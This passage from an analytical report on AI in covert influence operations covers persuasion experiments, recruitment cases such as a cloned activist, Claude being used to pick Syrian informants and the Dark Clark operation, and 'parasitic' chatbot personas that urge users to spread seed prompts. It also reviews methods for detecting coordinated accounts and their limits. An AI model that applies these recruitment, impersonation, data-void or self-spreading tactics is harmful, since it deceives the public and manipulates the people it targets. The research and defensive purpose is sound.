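Matz and colleagues reported more success matching messages to psychological traits. They ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, using GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements, health messages and political appeals. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. For instance, extraverts preferred an iPhone ad written for extraverts.

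Most of these tests compared a message matched to the reader with one written for a different sort of person. Only the last sub-study compared personalised ads with general ones. It had 297 participants, whose personality scores the researchers already held. Those who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a general ad. For Nike sneakers there was no significant difference. Neither result is strong evidence about political messages. A stricter test used speeches on climate action and showed each person only one. People rated a speech that suited their politics as more effective, but they did not offer to donate significantly more.

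In four British studies by Simchon and colleagues, one with 440 people and the others with about 800 each, participants rated how persuasive they found ten Facebook-style political ads. The researchers measured the mismatch between the level of openness to experience each ad appealed to and the participant's own. With real, human-written ads, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect was weaker with AI-written ads, at 0.03 for those ChatGPT had rephrased and 0.01, which was not statistically significant, for GPT-3's versions.

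Telling people that messages are tailored to them does not seem to protect them. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, but this did not significantly change the effect of matching ads to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, after testing pop-up warnings in three studies.

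### Newer results

Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that tailoring might matter more in a conversation than in a single message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans each debate a question, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were told the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

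When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 26.0 to 160.7 per cent. Human opponents did not become measurably more persuasive with the same information, though they had little time to use it.

The 81 per cent combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from not having the facts to having them, although it is often taken as the effect of personalisation alone. Without the facts, GPT-4 had odds 21.9 per cent higher than a human, which was not significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 per cent. That difference was only just significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues found no clear change in writing style that would explain it. They suspect that GPT-4 used the facts to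 choose which issues to raise.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by contrast, reports two experiments in which AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation did demonstrably better than a single general message. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study of AI conversations, published in Science, also found that personalisation added little.

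Work published in 2026 leaves open whether personalising an appeal makes it more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that LLMs outperformed people in appeals for donations across levels of personalisation, but this compares AI with human writers, not personalised appeals with general ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which tailoring worked, alongside large studies in which it added little to a strong general prompt. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* does not settle the question either, because only one study in its review explicitly used personalisation.

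### Why the results differ

These experiments all concern tailoring, but they ask different questions:

| Study | Tailored message compared with | Information used | Format | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | The best single ad | One to four traits, and earlier viewers' reactions | Video | Support for a policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A general message by GPT-4 | One to nine personal facts | Short text | Support for a policy |
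| Matz and colleagues | Mostly a message for another type of person | Personality, moral or political outlook | Ads and speeches | Rated persuasiveness and willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads that fitted the reader less well | Openness to experience | Facebook-style ads | Rated persuasiveness |
| Salvi and colleagues | A human opponent, and GPT-4 without data | Six personal facts | Live debate | Agreement with a proposition |

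Whether tailoring appears to work probably depends most on the message it is compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, correctly tailored messages did 1.71 points better than wrongly tailored ones but 1.37 points worse than general ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that a matching message may look good because the mismatched one puts people off. The useful comparison for an operator is with the best general message, and tailoring does least well in that comparison.

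The two models also had different information. Tappin's model had learned from how thousands of people reacted to the same ads, while GPT-4 had to predict from someone's age or religion what would convince them. A covert operator is usually closer to GPT-4's position, and would often rely on inferred traits that are wrong for some people. Such errors seem to make messages less persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to false facts about the recipient raised support by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the general ones.

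The difference between the results for static text and debate is harder to interpret. A live opponent can respond to what someone has just said, which may make a few background facts about that person more useful. Yet *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from interaction, and Salvi and colleagues' result comes from a structured debate in which the researchers assigned people a side. That single result is promising but needs replication.

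People can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. In the charitable-giving experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told*, changing an AI's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Very little of the evidence comes from outside surveys and laboratories. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, Amieur, Roussillon and Goga ran AI-written personalised ads on Meta's platforms, and they describe effectiveness in real settings as largely unexplored. Most of the experiments above used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are far less capable than the models of late 2026. Newer models might tailor messages better, but they might also write better general messages, and the value of tailoring depends on how much more persuasive the tailored ones are.

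### What one percentage point means

Suppose 100,000 people read a message about a policy that half of them already support. A general message that raises support by five percentage points would increase the number of supporters from 50,000 to 55,000. If tailoring the message adds one more point, it wins over another 1,000 people. The operator could gain as many supporters by showing the general message to another 20,000 people.

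This assumes that everyone reads the message. If only 2 per cent of the 100,000 do, tailoring gains 20 people. Most of the campaigns Anthropic found reached few real users, so finding an audience was a bigger problem for them than tailoring the message.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured support with five questions, and on a scale like that an average gain of one percentage point can come from many people becoming slightly more favourable, without anyone changing sides. Simchon and colleagues give a larger figure from a simulation, in which matching ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They point out that elections are often decided by fractions of a percentage point. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of an ad's persuasiveness passed the middle of the scale, so the figure is not an estimate of changed opinions or votes.

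### Messages written for chatbots

Some operators may be writing for AI systems as well as for people. When a chatbot answers a question about the news, it may search the web and summarise what it finds. If an operator's page is among the results, the chatbot can repeat the page's claims in a neutral tone to someone who would never have visited the site. Marketers call the legitimate version of this practice generative engine optimisation, and *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of its effect on visibility in elections.

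The best-known covert example is the Pravda network, a large collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspected that they were meant for the software that gathers text for AI models. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots often repeated them.

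Later academic work attributed such answers mainly to gaps in the available sources. If a claim is obscure, reliable outlets may have written nothing about it, and the chatbot uses the network's pages because it finds little else. If this is the cause, the network's claims should turn up mainly in answers about stories that few others have covered, whereas if the network had altered what models learn in training, they should also turn up in answers about well-covered subjects. NewsGuard started with the network's own false claims, so its audit is better evidence of what happens when a user asks about one of them than of how often users come across them.

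Even if gaps in reliable coverage explain the problem, operators can create those gaps themselves. If they invent a scandal about a minor official, there will be no reliable coverage of it, and until someone checks the story, their pages may be the only ones a chatbot can find.

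## How real people are recruited to act

Fake accounts cannot carry a sign at a rally or testify in person, so operators who want this done have to recruit real people.

Published cases tend to follow the same sequence, although few include every step. The operator looks for people with a grievance or a need, such as anger at the police or a shortage of money, and contacts them while posing as an activist group, an employer or someone else they trust, such as a person they know. The operator makes a small request first, then a larger one to those who agree, and tries to get many of them to act together.

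The Internet Research Agency worked this way around the 2016 US election. According to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report for the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency was telling its staff as early as 2014 to find Americans who could be useful, at first by spreading its posts. In its manual, the agency told staff to contact influential people personally and ask them to support a topic. It counted the contact as a success even if the person only shared its material. Sometimes the agency only wanted advice. The second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russian interference describes an employee who posed as an American and learned from a grassroots organisation in Texas that the agency should concentrate on "purple states", which either party could win.

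The agency usually earned people's trust before it asked for anything. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that staff put most of their effort into making personas credible, partly through harmless posts that like-minded people would enjoy. A Facebook page called "Army of Jesus" gained more than 216,000 followers with Christian messages and Bible passages. On 1 November 2016, a week before the election, the agency used the page to claim that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, then went back to religious posts the next day. A page with such an audience can just as easily be used to invite people to a rally.

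### How the numbers multiply

People drop out at every step, so the number who finally act is the product of several rates:

A = N × r × c × a × d

Here N is the number of people the operator contacts, r is the share who reply, and c is the share of those replies the operator has time to pursue. Of the people in these conversations, a is the share who agree to act, and d is the share of those who agree who then do it. The figures below are hypothetical.

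| | Staff alone | An LLM pursues every reply | The LLM also doubles the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies (5 per cent) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Conversations pursued | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| People who agree (20 per cent, or 40 in the last column) | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| People who act (30 per cent) | 6 | 30 | 60 |

In this example, the staff can manage only 100 conversations, and six people act. An LLM that follows up on all 500 replies raises the total to 30, even if it is no more persuasive than the staff. It would have to be twice as persuasive to reach 60.

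Of these rates, AI conversation most clearly raises the share of replies that an operator can pursue, especially when the operator does not speak the recruits' language. An LLM's effect on the agreement rate is less certain, because most of the persuasion experiments measured opinions, not whether people would do a favour for a stranger. An LLM could also send reminders to people who have agreed, but none of the cases below includes a measurement of whether that works. The rates may not be independent. If a persistent chatbot gets more half-hearted people to say yes, a smaller share of those who agree will probably turn up.

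Some campaigns need only a few people to act. If an operator wants a photograph of an event to place in the press, one completed action may be enough.

### The 2016 rallies

The Internet Research Agency organised its rallies without generative AI, but they are the best-documented example of the full sequence. The U.S. Department of Justice report describes the procedure. An employee announced an event through an established persona, such as a Facebook group or a Twitter account, and sent direct messages to many of its followers asking them to come. The employee then asked an American who had shown interest to coordinate the event, usually claiming that the persona had another commitment or was in a different part of the country. Next, the employee told journalists about the rally and referred them to the American coordinator. Afterwards, the agency posted photographs and videos of the event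 on its accounts.

When Facebook deactivated the agency's groups in mid-2017, "United Muslims of America" had more than 300,000 followers, "Don't Shoot Us" more than 250,000 and "Being Patriotic" more than 200,000. As these names suggest, the agency recruited across the political spectrum. The earliest rally that Mueller's team found was a "confederate rally" planned for Houston in November 2015. From June 2016 until the election, almost all the rallies concerned the presidential race. Many promoted Donald Trump, including three in New York, a series in Florida in August and another in Pennsylvania in October. In the weeks after the election, the agency paid for black social justice rallies.

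The agency paid some people to carry out larger requests, and from March 2016 its budget included payments for "activists". It paid a woman in Florida more than $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison jumpsuit, and supplied materials for a prop prison cell at one event. It paid another activist more than $1,000 in connection with several of the social justice rallies. Staff also kept records of recruits. One spreadsheet listed more than 100 Americans recruited through Instagram, with their contact details, tasks and the account that had recruited them.

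Bangor Daily News' *Russians got thousands of Americans to RSVP for phony political events* (2018) quotes figures that Facebook gave in an answer to Senator Kamala Harris. The agency had created 129 events on 13 Pages. About 338,300 accounts viewed them, 25,800 marked themselves as interested and 62,500 said they were going. About 18 per cent of viewers therefore said they would attend, a very high rate for an invitation from strangers, though many of the viewers probably already followed the group that was inviting them.

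The last rate in the sequence, the share of people who attended after promising to, is unknown. Facebook had no data on whether the events took place. Mueller's team identified only "dozens" of rallies, so some of the 129 events may never have happened or may not have been rallies. Some rallies drew few people or none, and others drew hundreds. The 62,500 promises, about 480 per event, were clicks and are weak evidence of turnout. If one person in twenty had kept the promise, average attendance would have been about 24, and if one in five had, it would have been nearly 100.

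A rally could be useful even if few people came. Trump's Facebook account posted about the Miami rally, and an agency employee using the persona "Matt Skiber" then sent a screenshot of the post to a Tea Party activist and wrote, "This is great!" Other employees claimed to work for a conservative grassroots organisation and asked people in the Trump campaign for signs and help with logistics. These events don't show whether any of this work affected turnout or votes.

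The agency's American department had more than 80 employees by July 2016, and many of those who ran its accounts also did the day-to-day recruiting. An LLM could have written the agency's invitations in better English and answered more of the replies, but the rallies also depended on a local coordinator and on people willing to attend.

### Dark Clark

The Russian operation that tricked schools in Peru also had paid employees in Latin America. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of its Social Research Center. The operators presented the centre as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. According to Lautman, they used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's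 conclusion that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and much of the material appeared to be the employees' own research, whereas the International Burke Institute had filled its website with stolen papers. People hired for ordinary research have little reason to be suspicious, and the operator needs no political grievance to exploit. It is less clear what Russia gained from articles about India. They may have been meant, like the Bible passages on "Army of Jesus", to build a reputation that the operators could use later.

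According to their internal reports, the operators emailed schools in May 2026 from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Schools are used to following the education authority's instructions, so the operators could skip most of the recruitment sequence and get them to act without a job offer or an existing relationship.

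Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how one Polish report prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first time it has given that rating to an operation it disrupted.

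The rating has a firm basis as a measure of spread, because the press articles and the politician's response are public. The number of schools that took part lacks a firm basis, because it comes from reports that the operators wrote for an unknown superior, and they had an obvious interest in making their work look successful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one of the school events took place, but its article may not be independent confirmation, because the operators said they had got stories into the Peruvian press.

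The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write the internal reports, and also to translate and edit material. In a minority of cases they had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Neither NPR nor Bot Mutiny describes the operators using ChatGPT to hire the researchers or write to the schools, the two acts that brought in real people.

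An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report did use AI to approach people. Its operators had ChatGPT polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft emails offering them to editors under seven false names. Around a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies influence operations, told NPR that AI had made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago.

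The editors were unwitting participants, and the operators' requests were part of their normal job. The same operators also posted batches of comments on social media, which drew little engagement. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations and found that those that place material in real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. An editor who accepts an article gives the operator an audience that the operator would otherwise have to build.

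### The cloned activist

Operators of the MEK's shared agent had it read about 8,400 of a real activist's posts to copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then began talking to his Telegram contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that the account used AI. Because the activist had already earned their trust, the agent did not need the months of harmless posts that an invented persona may need.

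The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile the people they wanted to reach inside Iran, using categories that included city and arrest history. They also analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people. On one occasion, the impersonating accounts sent a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operation was also slow to reveal its politics on Instagram, where its first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin and so looked like neutral news.

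Anthropic describes the case as an attempt to recruit inside Iran but does not identify anyone who joined the movement or acted because of these conversations. The evidence is strong only for the early steps, in which AI helped choose people, imitate someone they knew and keep them talking.

In an espionage case from the same report, AI was involved in more of the recruitment process. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted informants who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator had Claude analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and pick out people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. Claude scored how approachable the candidates were and wrote the first messages in Syrian Arabic. Over several days of conversation, it translated replies as they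 arrived and advised the operator, who spoke no Arabic, on how to continue. The operator also had Claude act as an Arabic-speaking expert to check the dialect and military terms in the messages.

The operator offered payment for information, but Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. This part of the work was meant to collect intelligence, so it was not an influence operation, although the same operator also planned to use accounts to mass-report Uyghur journalists. The case is still the clearest evidence for the middle column of the table above, because without AI, an operator who spoke no Arabic would have needed an interpreter to pursue any of these conversations.

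### Testimony for the United Nations

The UAE operator had Claude write testimony for two speakers at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, and needed diplomats to accept the speakers as independent. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so that material serving one side in Sudan's war would seem to come from local witnesses. The operator also instructed that neither speech mention the UAE.

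Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The second statement is more cautious and accompanies the detailed findings, so it is safer to conclude only that the operator prepared the speeches. Anthropic also does not say whether the two speakers knew who had written their words. If they did, they were the operator's accomplices rather than unwitting participants.

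### Recruiting with money

Fraudsters use the same recruitment sequence, and their cases provide some of the best evidence of how AI is used in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Wrong Number", a scam that probably originated in Cambodia. It began with messages offering high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts. People who responded moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

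OpenAI divides the scam into the "ping", the "zing" and the "sting". The ping is the first contact. In the zing, recruits do simple tasks, hear about bonuses and see how much they have supposedly earned. Some receive a small payment, which gives them a reason to trust the employer. The operators encourage others to recruit new members, sometimes by holding a dinner. In the sting, recruits have to pay to unlock a larger reward, starting with a deposit that can reach several hundred dollars.

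The scammers promised recruits more than $5 for a single TikTok like. This should have looked suspicious, because some online sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand likes, making the offer over 500 times the market price. OpenAI saw recruits demanding refunds, which shows that people still paid the scammers. It also found genuine users defending the companies on social media, advocacy that the operators could not easily have faked.

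The operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their own replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. They also used it to write some of the job offers. At least once, a user asked it to invent a group conversation in which several personas discussed their earnings, apparently to encourage the real participants. The routine first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram do not seem to have come from ChatGPT, probably because a fixed text was good enough. The operators needed AI once people started to reply, which fits the idea that AI mainly lets a few people manage many conversations.

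This was a scam with no political aim, and OpenAI could not measure how many people it reached. But a political operator could also start by paying people to like a post, and those likes would already be a small piece of work for an influence operation.

Money has also drawn people into sabotage in Europe. In Britain, Dylan Earl admitted his part in an arson attack in March 2024 on an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had been in contact on Telegram with people working for the Wagner Group, and he and an associate brought other men into the plot. Lithuanian prosecutors described a similar arrangement behind a fire that May at an IKEA store in Vilnius, for which young Ukrainians expected €10,000. In these cases, recruiters asked for a crime almost from the start and relied on money instead of gradual persuasion.

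AI's role in this kind of recruitment is undocumented. A handler could use an LLM to translate messages or look for candidates, as the operator in the Syrian case did. But a short offer of cash takes little skill to write, and the known attacks required only a few recruits.

### Chatbot personas with no operator

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected cases of chatbots, most often ChatGPT running the model GPT-4o, that took on a lasting persona during long conversations. The personas typically claimed to have awakened and spoke in mystical language about spirals and recursion. Some encouraged their users to publish manifestos, set up online communities or campaign for AI rights. Users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

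This resembles the sequence human operators use. A user who is lonely or curious comes to trust the persona, starts sharing a few of its messages and may eventually promote it in public. No operator has to plan this, because a model that tends to go along with its user can develop a persona by elaborating on what the user seems to want. If some versions of the persona include a request to pass them on, those versions will spread further than the others, as chain letters do. The term "parasitic" describes this pattern of spread, whether or not the chatbot has a goal of its own.

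Lopez's evidence is enough to show that the phenomenon existed, because many users posted similar texts under their own accounts. It is much weaker evidence of how common the phenomenon was. The cases came from public posts, mainly on Reddit, and people who ignored such a persona had no reason to write about it. The posts also seldom include the whole conversation, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot first proposed spreading the message or the user asked for it. Users also copied one another's prompts, which could explain some of the similarity.

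In a controlled test, researchers could give several models the same seeds and count how often each one urged the user to share them. With complete chat logs, they could also see whether the user or the model suggested sharing first. Without that evidence, Lopez's cases support the claim that a chatbot persona can enlist some people to spread it, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often this happens. Such cases also make covert campaigns harder to detect, because many genuine accounts can post nearly identical text without anyone directing them.

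## How platforms find accounts that act together

A campaign can make each of its accounts look ordinary, so investigators compare accounts with one another. A single username change isn't suspicious, but a group of accounts is unlikely to keep passing the same usernames around by chance. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared usernames with others. Six of them took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as political fundraisers in an apparent attempt to take money from both sides.

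The standard tool for finding accounts that act together is a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance or shared interest would explain. Platforms publish little about how they build these networks. The best-documented methods come from academic researchers, who use public posts and data that Twitter released about campaigns it had removed.

### The standard method

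Researchers established the approach around 2020. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues looked for Facebook pages and groups that shared the same link almost simultaneously, then connected only those that did so repeatedly. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind such a rule, which is that several accounts often share a link, but are unlikely to keep doing so within a short time of each other unless they coordinate. Pacheco and colleagues extended the idea to any behaviour that leaves a record. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) then treated coordination as a matter of degree.

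The method starts with a table that has a row for each account and a column for each item that accounts might have in common, such as a link, a hashtag, a reposted message or a time slot. Each cell holds the number of times the account used the item. The researcher multiplies that number by a weight:

weight = log(N / df)

Here N is the number of accounts and df is the number that shared the item. An item that every account shared has a weight of log 1, which is zero. Rarer items have higher weights because two strangers are less likely to come across them independently.

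The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

In this formula, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' weighted numbers for item i. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

Researchers use these similarities as links between accounts in a network, discard the weak links and look for clusters among the accounts that remain. Pacheco and colleagues did this with reposts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns attacked during the Syrian civil war. They kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of links and treated each group of accounts still connected as a cluster. One prominent cluster reposted messages in favour of the White Helmets, and another reposted messages against them.

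To see what the weights do, suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts, and four of them, A, B, C and D, each shared five links. A and B have three links in common, which nobody else shared. C and D have only one link in common, a news story that 500 accounts shared. Each of the four accounts' remaining links was also shared by one account outside its pair.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Links in common | 3 | 1 |
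| Accounts that shared each of those links | 2 | 500 |
| Weight of each link in common | log(1,000/2) = 6.21 | log(1,000/500) = 0.69 |
| Similarity without weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Similarity with weights | 0.60 | 0.003 |

Without weights, C and D look a third as similar as A and B. Adding weights reduces the similarity between C and D to almost zero, because half of all accounts shared the only link that C and D have in common.

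However, cosine similarity measures proportions, not volume, so if C and D had shared only the popular story, their similarity would be exactly 1. Researchers therefore exclude accounts with little activity. For the White Helmets network, Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten reposts.

Researchers also have to decide how many links between accounts to keep, and no theory gives the right number. A strict cut-off flags fewer innocent accounts but misses more of the campaign. Nizzoli and colleagues objected that any fixed cut-off is arbitrary, and that a typical one would have removed almost all of their network. They first used a statistical filter to remove links that carried little information, whatever their strength. Then they raised the cut-off in small steps and looked for clusters at each one. A group that stays together until only the strongest tenth of links remains has a coordination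 score of about 0.9. The score measures how tightly a group acts together, not whether anyone is deceiving the public.

### How often chance produces a match

Timing is one of the most intuitive signs of coordination, but unrelated accounts often post at nearly the same moment. Suppose two accounts each post 20 times a day, and an investigator counts every pair of posts, one from each account, that fall within 60 seconds of each other. Each post has a window of 120 seconds around it, so the expected number of chance coincidences is:

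n₁ × n₂ × 2w / T = 20 × 20 × 120 / 86,400 ≈ 0.56

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts, w is the time limit in seconds and T is the number of seconds in a day. Two strangers would match by chance about once every two days, so a single match is no evidence of coordination, and even 17 in a month would be normal.

Five matches in one day would be more surprising. If coincidences follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, two unrelated accounts would have at least five matches on about one day in 3,600. But 1,000 such accounts make 499,500 pairs, and about 140 of them would have at least five matches on an average day. An investigator who searches every pair therefore needs a much stricter standard than one who already suspects two particular accounts.

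Comparing what accounts post, as well as when they post, makes chance matches much rarer. If one in 100 coincidences in timing also involved the same link, two strangers would post the same link within a minute of each other about twice a year. This is why Giglietto's rule, which combines link, timing and repetition, is stronger than a rule based on any one of them. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. They considered this so unlikely between strangers that they kept every match.

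The formula assumes that the accounts post independently and spread their posts evenly over the day, but real people do neither. If both accounts post only during the same eight hours, the expected number of coincidences triples to 1.67. If both post ten times in the hour after a bombing, the expected number is 3.3 for that hour alone, even though the two users may not know each other.

A researcher can build a chance model from the data instead of using a formula. For example, they can shuffle the table of accounts and items many times, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same, and recompute the similarities each time. If a real pair is more alike than it is in nearly all of the shuffled versions, popularity and activity cannot explain the resemblance. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this test but left it for future work. A more careful version would shuffle posts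 only within the same hour, to allow for sleep and for the rush of posts after a news event. No shuffle can rule out every innocent cause, such as two people following the same obscure newsletter.

### Tests against known campaigns

For years nobody could say how accurate these methods were, because researchers did not know which accounts belonged to campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) compared 49 million tweets from Twitter's archive of removed operations with about 13 million from ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects. The campaigns came from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and the researchers combined the last two.

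They reported AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The researchers tried the cut-offs from earlier studies, then tuned them to get the best result on the labelled data:

| What the accounts had in common | AUC with earlier cut-offs | AUC with tuned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same users within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 |
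| Reposting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The earlier cut-offs performed barely better than chance, partly because their designers had made them strict to protect innocent users. Even with tuning, the results are modest. They are also a best case, because an investigator facing a new campaign has no labels to tune with.

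The usual method keeps pairs of accounts that are very similar to each other. Luceri and colleagues got better results by keeping accounts that resembled many other well-connected accounts, a property called eigenvector centrality. Any two accounts in a campaign of 200 may be only weakly similar, but the similarities may add up to a great deal across the whole campaign. The change raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, by 0.42 on average. Recall, the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector finds, stayed about the same.

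In the same study, no single behaviour was enough to find campaign accounts in every country. The network of shared links included 94 per cent of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones. The network of accounts that reposted the same tweets included 59 per cent of the Russian accounts and 94 per cent of the Cuban ones. A network that combined all five behaviours included at least 84 per cent of the accounts in every country, and its AUC was about 0.83.

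A classifier trained on accounts' positions in the combined network did even better, with a precision of 0.96 and an AUC of 0.94. When the researchers pooled all the countries, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.70, meaning that about 5% of the accounts the classifier flagged were not campaign accounts and that it missed 30% of the accounts that were.

These scores may be inflated. The archive contained every tweet by the removed accounts, whereas the researchers had at most 100 from each ordinary user. In the Chinese data, campaign accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets each and ordinary accounts 46. An account with more tweets has more chances to have something in common with other accounts, so the campaign accounts may appear central partly because of how the researchers collected the data.

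Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tried a signal that does not depend on any shared item. They wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. They split the string wherever the user had stopped for more than an hour, and measured how much each session differed from the one before:

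distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of session x, and xy is sessions x and y joined. If the second session repeats the patterns of the first, the joined text compresses to little more than the size of one session alone, and the distance is close to zero. The researchers summarised each account's distances in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on those numbers. Accounts in the same campaign changed their behaviour in similar ways, perhaps because the same people or software ran them.

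Across 32 past campaigns, this method had an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, and 1 is perfect. Three older methods, all based on Pacheco's approach, scored 0.76 for synchronised activity, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for reposts. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67, which is higher than the hashtag and repost methods scored.

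The comparison gives the new method an advantage, however, because its classifier was trained on other accounts from the same campaign. A platform can do this only if it has already found part of the network. The method's results also varied, from 0.71 for a Qatari campaign to 1.00 for one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign.

The equal split between campaign and ordinary accounts matters even more. The reported scores correspond roughly to a detector that finds 88 per cent of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 11 per cent of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to a campaign, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 1,089, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. The real proportion of campaign accounts differs greatly from one conversation to another. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for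 evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, built repost networks from similar Twitter data. Campaign accounts made up 140 of the 275 accounts in a Spanish network, but only 7 of 10,141 in a Russian one.

### Following links from one platform to another

Campaigns rarely stay on one site, but each company normally has data only about its own site. Links can help connect accounts across sites, because a web address is the same wherever someone posts it. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) compared accounts on X, Facebook and Telegram that discussed the US election in May and June 2024. The data covered about 178,000 accounts on X, 15,500 Telegram channels and 6,100 Facebook pages and groups.

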